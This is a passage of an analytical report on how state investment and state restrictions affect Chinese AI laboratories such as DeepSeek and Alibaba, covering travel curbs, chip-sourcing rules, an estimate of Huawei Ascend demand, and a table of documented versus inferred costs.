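The evidence of control over people is better. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that in May 2026 government agencies began requiring some leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. That could make it harder for the specialists to attend conferences, recruit, or work with partners who run offshore data centres. State investment can't explain why regulators chose these two companies, because DeepSeek's first funding round had not yet closed and Alibaba is a private company.

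### What a laboratory gets in return

Liang stayed in charge of DeepSeek through both funding rounds, which shows how little control a laboratory may have to give up. But his position was unusual because he had a fortune of his own to invest and more willing investors than he needed. A laboratory that relied on one city for its next round could not set such terms.

State shareholders can also help with compute and customers, as China Mobile might for Moonshot. A laboratory might accept some loss of flexibility in exchange for a large, reliable cluster or a place in a telecom operator's services, but no laboratory has disclosed such a contract with a state shareholder.

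The most ambitious defence of the chip requirements is that they give Huawei and its competitors customers they can count on, which pays for better hardware that the laboratories can later use. A rough calculation suggests how large that market could be. The draft plan would spend about 400 billion yuan a year. Suppose half goes on servers, and Chinese suppliers provide 80% of them:

400 billion × 50% × 80% = 160 billion yuan a year

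At $20,000 per processor plus 38% for the rest of the server, that would buy about 850,000 Ascends a year, more than half of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Sales on that scale would justify a lot of spending on new chip designs and software.

But for the next year or two, memory and factory capacity limit Huawei's production more than demand does, so a guaranteed state buyer would take processors that a laboratory might have bought. The laboratory could rent them back from a state cloud, but it would have less say over how the operator arranged the cluster and who else used it. The requirement is therefore more likely to help laboratories around 2028 than in 2027, when DeepSeek and others will want far more chips than they have.

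### Documented and inferred costs

| Cost | State of the evidence | Would refusing state money avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's loss of American chips | Official US decision | Probably not; the stated ground was military |
| Registration before exporting certain AI technology | Official Chinese requirement; final rules pending | No |
| Delay to DeepSeek's R2 | One newspaper report from unnamed sources | No; it came before any state investment |
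| Approval for American capital | Reported from unnamed sources; effect on funding unknown | No |
| Only Chinese chips in state-funded data centres | Guidance reported from two sources; effect on laboratories inferred | Yes, if the laboratory can find other capacity |
| Forced repurchase of shares | Clauses are common; the laboratories' own terms are unknown | Only partly; private investors use them too |
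| Distrust of state-owned companies abroad | Conversations at one conference | Yes, if foreigners react to ownership rather than nationality |
| Interference by state shareholders in research | No known case at a frontier laboratory | Yes |

The best-documented restrictions come from being a Chinese frontier laboratory, and a company with only private shareholders would face most of them too. The evidence for restrictions that come from accepting state money is largely inference. Those restrictions could grow as state-linked investors, most of whom bought into DeepSeek only in the autumn of 2026, start to ask for something in return.
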